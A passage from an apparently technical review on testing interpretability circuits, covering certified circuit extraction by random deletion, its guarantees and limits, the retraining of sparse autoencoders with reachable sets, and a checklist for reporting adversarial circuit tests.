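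The same test could be used in a repair loop. For the IOI circuit, a researcher could extract several circuits from sentences about necklaces and several from sentences about other objects, then run each circuit on both groups. If the edges from the necklace circuits improve the match to the model on both groups, the original extraction probably missed part of a shared mechanism. If they help only on necklace sentences, the model may have a separate route for those sentences. Bayat Makou and colleagues' test counts correct answers, so the researcher should also compare gaps.

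Their results also suggest that the choice of discovery inputs can matter even when the mechanism is the same. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common tokens, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare tokens. Harder inputs seem to have made the extraction keep more edges, and the larger circuits also worked on easier inputs. This would be a reason to include difficult prompts in the discovery data. However, the pattern reversed in four of the five models on a subject–verb agreement task, where the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger.

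### Circuits that survive changes to the discovery data

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use random deletion to separate stable components from those that depend on a few examples. Their procedure works with any extraction method:

1. Delete each discovery example independently with probability p, and extract a circuit from the examples that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
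3. Keep a component if the counts show, with high confidence, that its true inclusion rate is above a threshold τ. Rule it out if its exclusion rate is above τ.
4. Leave all other components undecided, and omit them from the circuit.

The guarantee concerns edits to the discovery data, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one example. Suppose two datasets differ by r edits. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes every example involved in the edits. Both datasets then leave the same subset, and the extraction method returns the same circuit. The edits can therefore change a component's inclusion rate by at most 1 − p^r. A rate above τ stays above one half if τ − (1 − p^r) is at least one half, which gives

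r ≤ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p.

For images, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. One edit cannot lower a rate of 0.95 below 0.55, but two could lower it to 0.31, so the guarantee covers only one edit. The guarantee holds for all components together with 99.9% confidence.

The paper's theorem states that the decision to keep or exclude a component stays the same, so the certified circuit would not change, but the proof shows only that the component would still win a majority vote. One edit could lower its rate from 0.96 to 0.56. Rerunning the full procedure with the threshold at 0.95 would then leave the component undecided and drop it from the circuit.

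Anani and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of 100 image classes from ResNet-101, an image classifier, using 50 photographs per class. For each circuit, they set everything outside it to zero and tested whether the network still recognized images of that class.

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Size, ordinary | Size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The discovery photographs | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
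| Unusual settings, poses or weather | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| Blurred photographs | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |

(Size is the share of components kept. For each test set, the table shows the size at which the circuit did best on that set.)

These figures measure how well the circuit does the task, not how well it matches the model. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuit is right 94% of the time and the full model 7%, so they must disagree on at least 87% of the images, and the circuit is a poor description of what the model does with them. The test also shows each circuit only images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%.

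Anani and colleagues take the gains as a sign that certification removes misleading components. In the circuit for digital watches, for example, the undecided components responded mostly to hands and wrists, while the certified ones responded to watch faces and dials. The gains depend on the architecture, though. On a vision transformer, the best accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points.

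In GPT-2 small, both kinds of circuit were right on every ordinary test prompt for IOI, a harder version of IOI and a variant of greater-than. The certified circuits were smaller, keeping 13% of the edges for IOI instead of 30%. On harder IOI prompts with added distractions, the full model was 79% accurate, the ordinary circuit 85% and the certified circuit 91%. The certified circuit therefore again disagreed with the model on at least 12% of these prompts.

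The certificates for these tasks cover between 8 and 59 edits to a set of 100 prompts. The largest need p = 0.99, which leaves one prompt on average and none in 37% of runs. If extraction from an empty set returned no edges, no edge could appear in more than 63% of runs, and none would reach the threshold. The paper doesn't explain how it handles empty sets, so the certificates for large numbers of edits are hard to assess.

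Even a flawless certificate of this kind would place no limit on the gap between the circuit and the model. It concerns which components the extraction selects, whereas a bound on the gap concerns what the circuit outputs. An extraction method that returned the same wrong circuit for every dataset would be perfectly stable. (Certified discovery in vision models, which uses a verifier, does limit the gap, but only near a few chosen images.)

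Stability can also make a circuit harder to repair. If a certificate covers nine edits to the discovery prompts, adding nine counterexamples can't overturn the majority vote on any certified component. If the certificate covers the exclusion of an edge that belongs in the circuit, the researcher would have to add more counterexamples, give them more weight or change the scoring rule.

### Retraining replacement networks

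Researchers repair a circuit by choosing different parts of a fixed model. When a replacement network fails, they can change its weights instead. Ladner and Althoff retrained a sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 in two ways, using 600 sentences for training and 200 others for testing. The first method added attacked inputs, which a short gradient search found inside the box around each training example. The second, described earlier, used reachable sets and penalized the size of the set of differences.

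When every coordinate could change by up to 0.1, attacked inputs lowered the median certified limit from 320 to 174, while reachable sets lowered it to 95. On the boxes built from paraphrases, retraining with reachable sets reduced the limit by about 90% for a typical sentence, to a median of about 50. But the limit was still above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences, and the highest was 51,200. Some of these high values may reflect an imprecise verifier rather than large real differences.

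Retraining did much less to keep the same features active. The verifier could still guarantee only two or three of the top 20. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2 itself, whose predictions also change when a sentence is reworded. The choice of 20 features may also be a reason, because after training with reachable sets, sentences activated an average of only 13.9 features, down from 74.4, so the top 20 would usually include some inactive ones.

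Having fewer active features makes the autoencoder's output easier to read, and retraining only slightly worsened its reconstruction of unmodified sentences. But the existing labels describe the original features, and retraining may have changed what those features respond to, so researchers would need to recheck the labels before relying on them.

### What to report

A report of an adversarial circuit test should give enough detail for another researcher to repeat the test and see how far the result extends. It should state:

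- the exact edges in the circuit, and whether the test kept only those edges or every outgoing edge of the selected components
- the domain, the number of different inputs in it, and the rule for pairing clean and patch inputs
- the ablation, the measure of disagreement and the tolerance, and whether the comparison is with the full model, a reference program or the right answer
- the search method and its full budget, including failed starts and tuning runs
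- the worst pair found, with its gap and the leading tokens of both the model and the circuit, recomputed in a separate run
- the average and the high percentiles, with the number of independent draws behind them, or the proven limit and the number of timeouts
- which inputs the researchers used to extract, select or repair the circuit, and which they first ran after fixing it
- for a repaired circuit, its size and its average and worst gaps before and after the repair, all measured on the same fresh inputs
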